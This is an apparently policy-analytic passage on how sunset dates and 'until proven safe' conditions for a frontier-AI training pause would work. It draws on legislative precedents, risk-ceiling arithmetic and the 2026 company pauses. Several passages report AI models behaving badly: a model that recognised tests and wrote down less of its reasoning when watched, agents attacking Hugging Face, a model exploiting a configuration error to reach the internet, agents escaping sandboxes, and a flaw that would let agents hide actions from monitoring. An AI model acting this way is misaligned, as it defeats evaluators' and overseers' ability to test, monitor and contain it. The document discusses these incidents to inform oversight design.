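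The other main argument is that a deadline makes legislators look at the evidence again. Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would force Congress to debate the army again and vote in front of the electorate. Gersen thinks a second look is most valuable for new risks, where the first law is likely to contain mistakes. People tend to overestimate a danger after a vivid event, and a temporary law lets legislators respond without committing themselves permanently. Lobbyists may also be more honest, because legislators who catch them misleading Congress can punish them at the next renewal.

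Legislators don't always use the evidence. Gersen reports that Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring, yet refused to extend a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a study of American states, found the most consistent gains where the expiry date applied to whole agencies. The institute concludes that sunsets work best when the threat of expiry is credible and lawmakers renew by choice, not habit. But the gains varied considerably between states, and a government agency facing review has little in common with a company waiting to train a model.

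Gersen also describes how temporary laws that require expensive changes can fail. Companies that expect such a law to lapse put off the changes, so the law seems to achieve little and legislators let it lapse. The same could easily happen to an AI pause. If laboratories expected to restart in 24 months and kept their best people on capability plans, a review would find little progress on safety, and critics could cite that as proof that pauses don't work. Independent scientists would provide better evidence because they don't profit from a restart.

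### The assault weapons ban, 1994 to 2004

In September 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic firearms for ten years. The House had approved the ban that May by 216 votes to 214, so a single defection would have produced a tie and defeated it. The ten-year limit may therefore have secured its passage, though nobody can show that it did. The law exempted weapons made before it took effect, and manufacturers raised production beforehand, much as the nuclear powers rushed to finish tests before the 1958 moratorium.

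On 2 March 2004 the Senate voted 52–47 to add a ten-year extension of the ban to a bill that would have protected gun makers from lawsuits. The National Rifle Association, the main gun lobby, wanted the protection but opposed the ban, and urged senators to reject the whole bill. They rejected it 90–8. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban lapsed on 13 September, seven weeks before a presidential election. Gersen cites a New York Times report that attributed the lapse to the association's lobbying and election-year politics.

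The ban would expire if just one chamber did nothing, so its opponents didn't have to persuade most senators that it was a bad law. Of the three laws considered here, the ban most resembles an AI pause, because it stopped an industry from making a product and the industry's allies were well organised.

### The tax moratorium that became permanent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of October 1998 barred state and local governments from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. The moratorium expired in 2001, and Congress revived it about five weeks later. It expired again on 1 November 2003, and five days later Senator Frank Lautenberg called it a "supposedly temporary law" in a speech that Gersen cites. That time Congress took 13 months to revive it. Congress extended it again in 2007, 2014 and 2015.

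Congress finally put a permanent ban into an unrelated bill on customs enforcement. The House passed the bill by 256–158 in December 2015, and the Senate by 75–20 the following February. Internet companies had lobbied for the moratorium throughout, and few legislators wanted to explain a new tax on their constituents' monthly bills. The main holdouts in the Senate also wanted to let states collect sales tax from online retailers. They gave way after the majority leader promised a separate vote on that.

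The lapses did little damage because Congress could make the extension retroactive. Congress could not fix a lapse in an AI pause this way, because a company that trained a stronger model during a 13-month gap would keep what it had learned.

### Section 702, still lapsed in December 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also collect messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners. Congress created the power in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024 an amendment that would have required a warrant to search for Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026). The 2024 renewal ran only to 20 April 2026, and Congress then spent two months trying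 to agree on another.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Five more years, with limited changes | More than a dozen House Republicans block it |
| 17 April | 18 more months, unchanged | House rejects it |
| 17 April | Extension to 30 April | Both chambers pass it |
| 29 April | Three more years, plus a ban on a government digital currency | House passes it 235–191 |
| 30 April | Extension to 12 June | House passes it 261–111, and it becomes law |
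| 5 June | Senate debate on the three-year bill | Senate refuses, 47–52 |
| 11 June | Another short extension | House rejects it 198–218, and the power lapses |

The dispute began over warrants, but other quarrels did much to prevent a renewal. Speaker Mike Johnson added the currency ban to win over Republican hardliners, although the Senate majority leader had repeatedly said the Senate would not accept it, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). President Trump then chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats who strongly supported the surveillance programme refused to extend it while Pulte was due to take over, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Trump also tied his support for an extension to an election bill, as the American Subcontractors Association's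 *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash* (2026) reported. In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), the privacy group EPIC blamed Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms.

The lapse also had milder consequences than legislators had feared. In March the surveillance court had approved the programme for another year, and the law allows collection to continue until that approval runs out on 17 March 2027. Before the June votes, the Brennan Center cited this in a briefing, *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*, to rebut warnings that surveillance would "go dark". Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called the lapse a gamble because no court had tested whether collection could continue after it. In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified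 that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Legislators can more easily hold out for better terms when little changes on the day a law expires.

The deadline did bring a fresh look at the evidence. Congress had made 56 changes to the programme in 2024. An inspector general reported in October 2025 that the FBI had implemented all the changes to its search rules, according to a newspaper editorial quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026). Yet CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) found that supporters and critics disagreed about how to interpret the programme's numbers.

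November's election opened another round of bargaining. Himes, who will chair his committee from January, urged Republicans to renew the power before the new Congress meets, because he expected "a very different 702" afterwards. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that some supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. More than two dozen advocacy groups asked party leaders not to do this, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. Congress had still not restored the power in early December (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

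A drafter cannot estimate from these three laws how often temporary laws lapse. They are famous because people fought over them, and three other laws might all have been renewed. Gersen's wider survey gives no rate either. He found that Congress sometimes renews temporary laws with hardly any debate, sometimes rewrites them and sometimes lets them lapse, and that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination seems to be the norm.

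### Who would want a two-year AI pause to lapse

In the hypothetical 24-month pause, with a sunset date of 31 December 2028, the leading laboratory would have the strongest reason to want a lapse. It could not improve on its best model, while weaker rivals could lawfully train theirs up to the same level, so its lead would shrink every month. Those rivals would gain from renewal until they caught up, and might then favour a lapse too. Investors in data centres built for the restart would also want the pause to end on time.

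Some businesses would benefit from renewal, such as software companies whose products depend on today's models and would struggle against stronger ones. Workers who fear replacement might support it too, along with safety researchers who need more time and officials whose jobs depend on the pause. But the main benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, would be spread over the whole population, and nobody would gain enough from it to hire a lobbyist. AI developers' gains from a lapse would be large, private and easy to calculate. Campaigners could try to offset this with public opinion, but broad support may not be enough when opponents only have to prevent a vote. The weapons ban lapsed in 2004 even though a Senate majority supported renewing it.

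Whether lawmakers extend a pause would also depend on existing law. If a licensing system were ready to take over, moderate legislators could let the pause lapse without leaving frontier AI unregulated. If no replacement were ready, some legislators who disliked the pause would probably vote to extend it. Companies that wanted the pause to lapse might therefore do better to support a mild licensing law in the first year than to attack the pause directly.

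### How an election or an incident could swing the vote

The hypothetical expiry date falls awkwardly soon after a US election. Americans elect a president and a new Congress on 7 November 2028. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2029, and the president takes office on 20 January. For the last eight weeks of the pause, the decision on whether to extend it would belong to the outgoing Congress, including members who had just lost their seats.

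If supporters of the pause lost ground in the election, they would want a long renewal immediately, much as Himes wants to settle Section 702 before January. If they gained seats, they would prefer a short extension so that the new Congress could set the terms. Opponents who had gained seats could wait for the pause to lapse, and so could an outgoing president who opposed the pause and could veto a renewal. A drafter who wants newly elected legislators to decide could set the expiry date for the middle of 2029, giving them about six months to hold hearings and vote.

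An incident could matter as much as an election, and its timing would be largely luck. Suppose events on the scale of July's attack on Hugging Face happen once a year on average, and each one alarms legislators for three months. The chance of at least one in the three months before expiry is then 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. If none occurred, Congress would vote with no recent scare in mind, even if the danger were the same.

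Whether an AI incident strengthened or weakened support for the pause would depend on the details. If an American company's existing model caused the damage, supporters would have a strong argument for keeping stronger models out of reach. If a foreign laboratory had trained a new model and used it in an attack, opponents could argue that the pause was restraining the wrong people. Two years without any incident would not settle the debate, because supporters could credit the pause and critics could conclude that the danger had never been great.

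### Signs that the date is negotiable

Some warning signs would appear a year or more before the expiry date. Customers who sign contracts that assume new frontier models in early 2029 expect the pause to lapse, while companies that publicly plan for a third year of it expect renewal. Another early sign is an official order or permit that will outlast the statute, as the surveillance court's approval did in March 2026. Such an order makes legislators more willing to miss the deadline because it reduces the consequences. For a pause, the equivalent might be a regulator's temporary freeze on large training runs, with the freeze continuing for some months after the law expired.

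If no committee has scheduled hearings for the review by month 18, and nobody has commissioned an independent report on safety progress, legislators are unlikely to base their decision on evidence. They will probably settle it by bargaining in the final weeks.

Closer to the expiry date, party leaders may discuss adding the renewal to a budget or defence bill. Senator Mark Warner said in November 2026 that this was the only way to renew Section 702 that year. Such discussion suggests that supporters doubt they can win a separate vote, and combining the bills lets holdouts on unrelated issues demand concessions.

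A short extension is the clearest sign that lawmakers are under pressure, but it doesn't show which side will win. In late 2005 Congress extended expiring parts of the Patriot Act, the main American counterterrorism law, for three months, and renewed most of them the following March. In April 2026 it twice extended the surveillance power in Section 702, but the power still lapsed in June.

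## Writing an "until proven safe" condition that can be tested

An end condition replaces the vote on an expiry date with a finding of fact, so lobbyists shift their attention from legislators to whoever makes the finding. Vague wording gives them more room to influence it. "Until proven safe" leaves almost everything open, including which harms count, how much certainty is required and who decides.

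A drafter could replace the phrase with one of four standards. The figures in these sample clauses are invented.

| Standard | The pause ends when... | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of no catastrophe | developers prove that the next generation of models cannot cause a catastrophe | Regulator or court |
| Risk ceiling | independent assessors put the chance of catastrophe below 0.1% a year | Licensed assessors |
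| Expert consensus and public consent | 80% of a named scientific panel judges the restart safe and the legislature approves it | Panel and legislature |
| Marginal test | another month of waiting would no longer reduce total risk, or would cost more than it saves | Expert board |

### Proof of no catastrophe

Mathematicians can prove that a short program always sorts a list correctly, because they can define "sorted" exactly. Nobody can define "catastrophe" that precisely or describe every situation a frontier model might meet. Most of the evidence that a model is safe would have to come from testing, which cannot establish a risk of zero. If a model gets through n independent trials without failing, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 such trials, the true rate could still be almost one in 1,000.

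Aviation regulators don't require zero risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, as the AI Futures Project points out. Confirming that rate through test flights alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, so manufacturers use the known failure rates of parts and the presence of backup systems to show that a design meets the limit. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a model.

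Tests are also weaker evidence if a model can recognise them. Safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). Suppose assessors think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous and must reduce that to 0.25%. They need evidence that is about 100 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If a dangerous model recognises half of its tests and misbehaves only in the others, it passes each test half the time, so a pass is only twice as likely to come from a safe model. Seven independent passes would be enough (2⁷ = 128). But if the model recognises every test of a particular kind, repeating that kind of test provides no further evidence of safety.

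A regulator who honestly required proof of safety could never lift the pause. If pressed to lift it, the regulator would probably count whatever evidence was available as "proof", and the law would not say how much was enough.

### A ceiling on estimated risk

Lawmakers can set a risk ceiling, which is the most danger they will accept. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave the example of a 1% risk per company per month that humanity dies out or permanently loses power over its future. Several independent assessors would have the same access to each frontier company as its employees have. They would estimate the risk from the company's work over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company. The estimates have to be forecasts because a single failure could be irreversible.

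The 1% comes from a rough calculation. In the AI Futures Project's example, regulation based on these assessments cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Dividing the 40% among three companies gave an average of roughly 1% each per month. This figure depends on the period chosen, since a 40% risk spread evenly over 18 months comes to 0.95% per company per month, but over 30 months it comes to 0.57%. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 30 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be 60%.

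A monthly ceiling therefore limits the total risk only loosely. Gan uses a slightly higher ceiling in his scenario and calculates that companies could stay within it for 30 months and still create a 77% risk, more than the risk at full speed. The actual risk would be much lower if most months fell well below the ceiling, as they do in his simulations of cautious policies. A drafter could avoid this problem by capping the total risk and deducting each month's estimated risk from a fixed allowance.

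The AI Futures Project concedes that a 1% risk is enormously high by aviation standards, but thinks even this could be extremely hard to achieve. Companies might need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for a model caught seeking unmonitored access to a data centre. The project suggests setting the ceiling at the level of risk the United States could achieve alone, then relaxing it if China accelerates. That makes some sense during a race, but in a law that sets the conditions for ending a pause, it would allow development to restart because a rival had become more reckless, even if AI had become no safer.

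The outcome can also depend on how estimates are combined. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 5%. The average, 1.9%, exceeds a 1% ceiling, but the median, 0.5%, does not. Using the average lets one pessimist keep a pause in place, but using the median could mean disregarding the only assessor who noticed a danger. Nobody can settle such a disagreement by checking track records, because no assessor has one for forecasting this kind of catastrophe. The law should specify the method before anyone knows which result it will produce.

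### Expert consensus and public consent

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that lasts at least until there is broad scientific consensus and strong public support for lifting it. To test for consensus, officials would need a list of experts, a precise question and a voting threshold.

Experts currently disagree widely about the risk. Gan quotes surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates ranged from 5% to 10%, and a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100. The AI Futures Project's example uses 75%. The estimates cover different periods and events, but the differences are too large for that to explain them fully.

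Who sits on the panel can decide the result in advance. If 80% of a 60-member panel must agree to a restart, 13 members can block it. A panel with 15 members who oppose superintelligence on principle would never approve a restart, whatever the evidence. Excluding everyone who works for an AI company would remove a conflict of interest, but it would also exclude many of the people who know the systems best. A panel might agree more easily on narrower questions, such as whether a company's monitoring would catch a model copying itself to an outside server. Even a consensus could be mistaken if the experts all relied on the same flawed tests.

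Public consent is easier to measure, but people's views on AI in general are weak evidence of whether they would support a particular restart. 80,000 Hours reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and some of them might still accept one more generation of models under strict supervision. Polls are also unreliable triggers when opinion is close. If 52% of the public supports a restart and the law requires a majority, a random poll of 1,000 people has about a one-in-ten chance of showing less than half in favour. A legislative vote avoids sampling error, but it brings back the bargaining involved in renewing a temporary law.

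### Resuming when waiting no longer helps

Under a marginal test, the pause ends once further waiting does more harm than good, so nobody has to show that AI is safe. Gan traces the idea to a 2021 model by Damon Binder and to the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

The simplest version compares two rates. Suppose people face a background danger at a rate r per year, which superintelligence would remove if it worked. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe from deploying it falls at a rate k per year as safety research advances. The best moment to deploy is when that risk has fallen to

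p = r / (r + k).

If k is 10% a year and the background danger is a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction from other causes, the best moment comes when the risk is about 1%. Including the ordinary deaths of people now alive, at about 1% a year, in the background danger raises that figure to about 9%.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts those deaths because he considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His models, which also allow for safety progress, better quality of life and a preference for earlier benefits, suggest that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the delay further.

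Under many of the assumptions in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The abstract, reprinted in a Marginal Revolution post of the same name (2026), calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the forum version, Bostrom cautions that he has left out the impersonal aim of minimising existential risk, along with other important factors. Counting future generations would make a catastrophe far worse and usually favour a longer wait. Lawmakers who adopt a marginal test therefore have to decide whose lives count, since safety assessors cannot decide that for them.

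Gan's version compares only the risks of catastrophe. One more month of waiting reduces cumulative hazard by

v = mA − w,

where m is the share of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of the models already in use. At the start of his scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. Waiting a month therefore saves about 0.117, far more than it adds. By month 15.9 of full-speed development the value is negative, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little later hazard left to reduce.

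A government can use this calculation to decide whether to begin a pause, but not when to end one. During the pause, safety research reduces A and w in the same proportion, so if waiting the first month is worthwhile, so is waiting every later month. Gan therefore finds that the best choice in his main comparison is either no pause or the longest one the deadline allows. A marginal test can end a pause only if research becomes less productive or the test includes other downsides of waiting, such as a rival's progress or deaths that better medicine could have prevented.

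Suppose those other downsides are equivalent to adding 0.01 to cumulative hazard each month. The table uses Gan's starting values, including a 75% risk at full speed, and changes only the productivity of safety research. It leaves out the growth in compute during the pause.

| Productivity of safety research | When the test ends the pause | Risk still ahead at the restart |
|---|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | Month 29 | 11% |
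| Half | Month 41 | 21% |
| A quarter | Month 47 | 40% |
| A tenth | Immediately | 75% |

Under this test, the less safety research achieves, the higher the risk at which companies can restart. That is logical, because waiting achieves little if researchers learn almost nothing, but few people would call the result "proven safe". The test also gives companies that want to restart a reason to report that safety research has stalled.

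Gan's figures give limited support to Bostrom's advice to pause late. If safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and half of what researchers learn early loses its value, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is month 9.2. That leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% if the pause begins immediately. But if early knowledge keeps its value and productivity stays constant, pausing immediately is best and leaves a 15% risk. A company that pauses late may also have exceeded a risk ceiling before the pause begins.

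### When a condition and a deadline contradict each other

A government might promise to keep risk below a ceiling and, because it fears a rival will catch up, to keep the pause from delaying development by more than a year. Gan has devised a test of whether it can keep both promises.

In his scenario, the most capable model would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month without any safety research, which corresponds to an average wait of about 11 days before catastrophe. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. This model's hazard rate is 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it about 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months.

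Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the government allows 12 months of delay, so 30 months are available. If research is less productive than Gan assumes, it will take proportionally longer than 17.2 months. If productivity falls below 57% of the assumed level, research will take more than 30 months, and no rule can satisfy both promises.

| Productivity relative to Gan's assumption | Minimum research time | Can a government keep both promises? |
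|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 months | Yes |
| 0.69 | 24.9 months | Just |
| 0.6 | 28.7 months | Unknown |
| 0.5 | 34.4 months | No |
| 0.25 | 68.8 months | No |

The minimum is optimistic because it leaves no compute for developing the final model, so Gan also looks for a policy that works. In that policy, a laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety research while its stock of compute quadruples. It then follows the normal 18-month path, using an eighth of its compute at the start instead of half, and devotes the rest to safety. The laboratory keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. Customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If a government can rule out productivity below the assumed level, a gentler version reduces that loss to 4.1%. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed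 level, Gan has neither found a policy that works nor shown that none exists.

A condition and a date can therefore contradict each other even though each seems reasonable alone. Under Gan's formula, if research turned out half as productive as expected, the government would have to allow at least 16.4 months of delay instead of 12, or raise the ceiling to at least 0.082 a month. If the law doesn't specify whether the condition or the date takes priority, officials will have to break one and defend the choice in court.

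All this depends on a productivity figure that nobody has measured. Gan derived it from the AI Futures Project's drop from 75% to 40%, which he treated as the effect of a 12-month pause. He also assumed that what researchers learn from today's models will fully protect later ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value, even the assumed productivity is too low for the policy that starts with a year of safety research.

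A smaller danger would make the promises much easier to keep. If full-speed development carried a 10% risk instead of 75%, and the ceiling stayed the same, researchers would need only about 6 months. Both promises would then pass the minimum-time test even if research were about a fifth as productive as Gan assumes. A government should run the calculation with estimates from both optimists and pessimists before it announces a ceiling and a deadline together.

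### What a safety case can establish

In many industries, assessors review a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An AI company might claim that its model won't escape human control while working as a programmer. It could support the claim by showing that the model lacks the skill to escape, that monitoring would catch an attempt in time, or that the model has no tendency to try. Making a safety case to end a pause on training is harder because the next model doesn't exist yet. The company would have to argue from smaller models, capability forecasts and its plans for containing anything unexpected.

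In August the AI Futures Project described regulation based on safety cases as its best guess at the ideal regime, though it would take time to prepare. A company could lower its assessed risk by using methods that were ten times less efficient but safer, or by withdrawing a model that misbehaved. A fixed limit on research compute gives companies less reason to do either. Such a limit also adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when the time is less valuable. But the organisation warned that under safety-case regulation, companies would press assessors for favourable findings, and a government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked.

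By the end of November, its blog had published an argument against starting with this approach. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) describes a system in which development continues until auditors find a company's argument for deploying a model unconvincing. He compares this to braking only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver expects. Even perfect auditors of deployment would miss some dangers, because a spy could steal a company's methods and use them to build a model that the company would never release.

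Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on loose judgment while under strong pressure to approve, and companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. He also acknowledges that auditors might instead hold American companies back for so long that an adversary built powerful AI first.

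If a safety case is the end condition of a pause, the cliff objection mostly disappears because development has already stopped. Theft remains a danger, since a pause doesn't protect methods a company has already discovered. The lack of a compelling way to make a safety case matters at least as much as before. Honest auditors might reject every case for years, and auditors who gave in to pressure would authorise a restart on weak evidence.

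Westover would first restrict AI research directly, for example by barring companies from using any model less than six months old to build new ones. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, independent auditors verify the figures, and governments limit the share devoted to improving capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An auditor can check a share of compute more easily than an argument about a model's intentions. But a company's compliance would not show that stronger models had become safe, so a pause enforced this way would still need another test for when to end. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable.

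The alternative might also be slow. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that writing a federal rule under existing law routinely takes 12 to 24 months, and that a single judge could then suspend it. Lifland, who gave Westover feedback on his post, accepts a role for case-by-case decisions despite these problems. He thinks the government should be able to block dangerous training and releases. Given the state of risk assessment, disputes over individual decisions seem unavoidable to him, but he prefers them to relying on companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

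### The company pauses of 2026

Several companies paused some of their work in 2026, which shows how conditions operate when the company that pauses also decides whether they have been met. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success), slowed other development and paused work on Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company stopped reinforcement learning for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

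That run was held back to tighten security and carry out more safety tests, according to 80,000 Hours. Astra recognised many of the tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it, so testers could rely less on both the test results and the written reasoning. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Carrying out tests was enough for a restart and a release, even though the tests hadn't established safety. OpenAI's safety framework also allows it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

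OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

This time the evidence was more specific. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said that in the exercise it had found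 no easy way for agents to get online undetected. That result is useful, but it doesn't rule out a more difficult escape or one detected too late.

OpenAI alone decided that these results justified its confidence. The day before OpenAI disclosed the restart, METR and another safety evaluator, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses found in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

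Anthropic has also judged its own conditions. In August it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. No law let anyone else decide when that pause should end. The company also set its own terms for postponing a pretraining run until January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The critic does believe that the company postponed something, because its stock market prospectus also reported a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. In December the run's planned start date had not yet arrived.

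Anthropic had earlier set a firmer condition for stopping, pledging to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that under the new policy the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. On 30 November, in a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that it was possible to build AI safely, but he named no test result that would change the company's mind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job but makes little attempt to argue for it.

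Companies might set firmer conditions together, since none of them wants to stop while its rivals continue. But an agreement to slow development could count as an illegal restriction on output under American competition law, and Holland & Knight found that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. Congress could create a wider exemption or impose a common test itself.

OpenAI's September condition could become such a test if outsiders judged it. For example, a law could have the regulator choose a team and give it the same access as employees for four weeks. Training could resume if the team failed to get an agent out of the company's systems undetected and confirmed that every known flaw was fixed. Officials could tell whether the company had passed, but they would know only that its containment had held against that team and those agents, so a more capable model would need a new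 test.

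## Judging whether a conditional pause would ever be lifted

A clear end condition doesn't guarantee that a pause will end. Researchers may never meet the condition, and even if they do, officials may refuse to lift the pause. Critics therefore argue that a conditional pause amounts to a permanent ban. Some supporters would accept a halt of several decades if safety took that long. Others think governments are more likely to lift a pause too early than to keep it too long.

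### How a temporary pause could become permanent

The researcher Matthew Barnett made the critics' case in a 2023 essay. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date. He argued mainly against an indefinite pause and was unsure whether a brief one would do more good than harm.

Barnett divided earlier moratoria into those that soon ended and those that became lasting bans. The first group included the halts on recombinant DNA research in 1974 and gain-of-function research in 2014. The second included the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing and the restrictions on human cloning and heritable gene editing. The nuclear example is weaker than he suggests, because that moratorium collapsed two years before the 1963 treaty that banned tests above ground.

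Germany is a closer parallel. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, its government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close every German reactor. In the United States, companies may still build nuclear plants, but capacity has barely grown since 1990. Barnett argues that this is partly because regulators could keep adding requirements. An AI regulator could likewise prevent a restart by adding requirements, without announcing a ban.

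Barnett expected governments to extend an AI pause by default, because no known method can prove that a system is safe. Many people worry most about a model that hides its intentions, and he doubted that researchers could rule this out within decades, let alone six months. The compute overhang would also keep growing during a long pause, which would make ending it more frightening, and governments might postpone the restart again. The pause could also attract supporters with other motives, such as workers who feared for their jobs, and they might want to keep it even after scientists had solved the safety problem.

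Barnett thought a long enough pause would probably require a worldwide police state. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, and he cited an estimate that better methods halve the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. If both trends continued through a ten-year pause, with prices halving every two and a half years, the cost of training a given model would fall by a factor of about 165,000, for example from $100 million to about $600. To stop everyone who could afford that, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers and scientific discussion everywhere. Barnett feared that the resulting distrust and corruption would outlast the pause. He also objected that a long pause would delay medical treatments and economic growth for people alive today.

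The $600 figure assumes that researchers keep improving their methods during the pause. Scher and colleagues would restrict such research to slow those improvements. Their draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 high-end chips outside monitored facilities. They estimate that without limits on research, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by two-thirds each year, so after three years a single chip could do the work of those 16. The restrictions are the kind of control Barnett objects to, although Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

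Barnett also doubted that the danger justified such measures. In 2023 he found the arguments for an AI catastrophe abstract, with little support from the behaviour of real systems, and he thought most advanced AIs could well be more ethical than most people. That part of his case weakened after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Supporters who expect a long halt

Scher and colleagues say their halt could last decades. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard it will be to align a superintelligence. They would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can shorten than for a short one that proves inadequate. They call it an irresponsible gamble to have AI do the alignment research, as some people hope to do to shorten the work. The first systems able to do the research may be neither aligned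 nor controllable, and waiting for more capable ones would add to the danger.

They do suggest what could justify lifting the halt: alignment researchers with a years-long record of solving problems, a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Leaders might add requirements about unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability. Each addition makes a permanent halt more likely. If the world had an 80% chance of meeting each requirement within 20 years, independently of the others, it would have a 41% chance of meeting the original four and a 21% chance of meeting all seven.

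In Persuasion, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti calls for an international prohibition on superintelligence, with no proposed end, because he sees no technical solution that would keep people in control of it. He warns that within a few years, building it might take so few resources that nobody could monitor the work. If he is right on both points, governments would have to make the ban more intrusive over time to keep it working.

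Whether a decades-long halt is too long depends partly on whose interests count. Barnett points out that about twenty years earlier, Nick Bostrom had calculated that a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by one percentage point. That calculation assumes that future people can replace those alive today, which Barnett found unconvincing. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people who already exist and favours far shorter delays.

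Supporters can also argue that a condition keeps the decision open, since a needless halt is easier to reverse than a premature restart. Governments could lift part of a halt. One reply to Barnett compared this to banning nuclear tests while allowing the laboratory research needed for better power plants, and suggested that experts could approve particular kinds of AI once they knew how to use them safely. But a condition keeps the decision open only if later governments are able to change the policy in practice as well as in law.

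### Pressure to lift a pause too early

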